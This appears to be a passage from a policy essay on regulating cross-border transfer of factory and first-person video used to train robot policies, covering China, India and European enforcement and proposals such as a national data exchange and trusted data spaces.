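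Most of these difficulties come from filming a whole workforce. In a couple of months, a few informed volunteers could produce as many hours as Mimic Robotics and BMW used. The rules would hinder a plan to put cameras on 10,000 German workers far more than they would hinder a company automating a particular job.

### How the benefit leaves while the footage stays

A trained policy is much easier to move than its training data. At the resolution of *Egocentric-100K*, footage on the scale of EgoScale would take up about 5 terabytes. A policy the size of π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, takes up under 7 gigabytes, nearly 800 times less. When a company sells a robot abroad with such a policy installed, it also exports the result of the training.

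A government could restrict the models too. China's draft of October 2026 would do this for large models trained on important data, but it exempts products made with those models. Privacy law is unlikely to stop an ordinary VLA policy, because it outputs movements, and nobody could reconstruct a worker's face from those. A world-action model carries more risk, since it predicts video and might reproduce a recognisable person or production line. Han Kun recommends testing whether a model's output reproduces its training samples.

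Localization laws cannot keep recordings in the country once they are public, but developers who use those recordings still take on some legal risk. Han Kun warns that users of open or purchased datasets should check how the original collector got permission, which would be hard to prove for much Indian factory footage.

Buyers can also record somewhere else. Narendran, an Indian lawyer who thinks the trade harms his country, expects localization alone would push the data companies to Kenya, Ethiopia or Bangladesh. Garment work is similar in these countries, so recordings made there would be almost as useful for training robots.

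### Could a country close its factories and still record abroad?

A government could stop foreigners from taking footage out of the country while its own companies record at home and buy video abroad. China is best placed to do this. Its developers can train on domestic recordings without an export procedure, buy Indian footage and download American datasets. Cory (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress in April that China's data governance was a sustained, state-directed strategy rather than a collection of separate policies.

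China's recent practice looks less like a strategy for hoarding robot data. The country relaxed its general transfer rules in 2024, and in 2026 officials in Tianjin cleared what Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data Export "Breaks the Ice", PaXini Secures First Deal* calls its first cross-border sale of embodied-AI data. PaXini makes touch sensors, and its recordings include force and texture readings that ordinary head cameras miss. These would be natural recordings to restrict if China wanted to keep its scarcest data at home. Gasgoo presents the sale as a template for other exporters, but its article relies heavily on PaXini's own account and adds that most high-quality Chinese data remains stuck in the country.

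One-way restrictions would matter most for work that foreigners can't film elsewhere. China dominates battery and solar-cell production, so a developer who wants to automate that work has few alternatives. But the factories there would probably refuse to sell such footage even without restrictions.

Other countries could respond with their own restrictions. India could restrict transfers to China with a government notice, and European law already causes problems for Chinese companies. According to Geopolitechs, battery data linked to a vehicle's identification number may count as personal data under the GDPR, so a Chinese manufacturer would need extra procedures to send it to its engineers in China. If every country kept its recordings at home, China would lose less than the others because it has so many industries, while American developers would have to record in the United States.

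### Enforcement and proposals

Regulators have punished companies for sending personal data abroad, but no published case seems to concern robot training data. Chang Tsi & Partners' *Alarm Bells For Multinationals On Data Compliance* (2025) reports China's first administrative penalty for unlawfully exporting personal data, in a case involving Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customers' details to France.

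European fines have been much larger. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data. These cases show that regulators will act over workers' data and that remote viewing from abroad can be enough to draw a fine. A robot maker that let engineers in Shenzhen watch identifiable video from a German plant would face the same questions.

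In *Cybersecurity 2026*, lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) predict that enforcement in China will intensify, but they confirm that ordinary data and limited amounts of personal information can leave the country freely.

When governments mention robot training data in official documents, they mostly call for more of it. In June 2026 Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a list of datasets that developers wanted, including first-person video of industrial assembly and warehouse work. One request was for a dataset with 99% accurate labels and with faces and private areas masked.

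Narendran makes the most specific proposal for keeping the benefit of recordings in a country. He wants India to create a national exchange to register training data of Indian origin and treat the people who contributed it as beneficiaries. Indian companies could trade the data and build robots with it, and some of the revenue would pay for training workers. The government would also buy Indian-made robots, perhaps starting with the railways. A 2020 government committee proposed a framework for non-personal data, but he says nobody built any institutions on it. Factories would have a reason to register their footage only if the exchange paid better than a private buyer, and he doesn't say how it would do that.

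### What restriction costs at home

China's rules for protecting data can discourage companies from using it. A company that reports holding important data must process it on systems with a high security rating, audit them every year, and get approval from both the data regulator and its industry's regulator before any export. DLA Piper therefore advises caution before making a formal report. Companies have an incentive to keep their collections small, or at least to avoid finding out what they hold.

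Rules based on volume make pooling especially risky. If officials applied the 2,000-hour criterion to factory video, ten factories with 1,500 hours each would all be below it, but their pooled 15,000 hours would be far above it. Whoever ran the pool would take on the security duties for all the footage. China's training centres already struggle to combine their recordings, and such a rule would give them another reason not to try.

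Researchers at CAICT and Tianjin University propose a "trusted data space" for sharing recordings without handing over the files. Each workshop keeps its own recordings and publishes a catalogue of them. Digital contracts control who may use the data and for what, and the system logs each use. This could reassure a factory that fears for its trade secrets, but only if it trusts the software and the other members.

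A country that restricts exports of its recordings also loses sales. Gasgoo describes strong foreign demand for Chinese recordings, and centres like the one in Liuzhou badly need customers. Foreign manufacturers might also do less of their advanced work in a country that won't let them learn from their own production lines.

Data-localization rules would hurt India more than China. China has robot makers that could use the recordings kept in the country. India has far fewer, so if it banned exports now, its data companies would lose most of their customers, and the people who earn a couple of dollars an hour filming their housework would probably lose that work.
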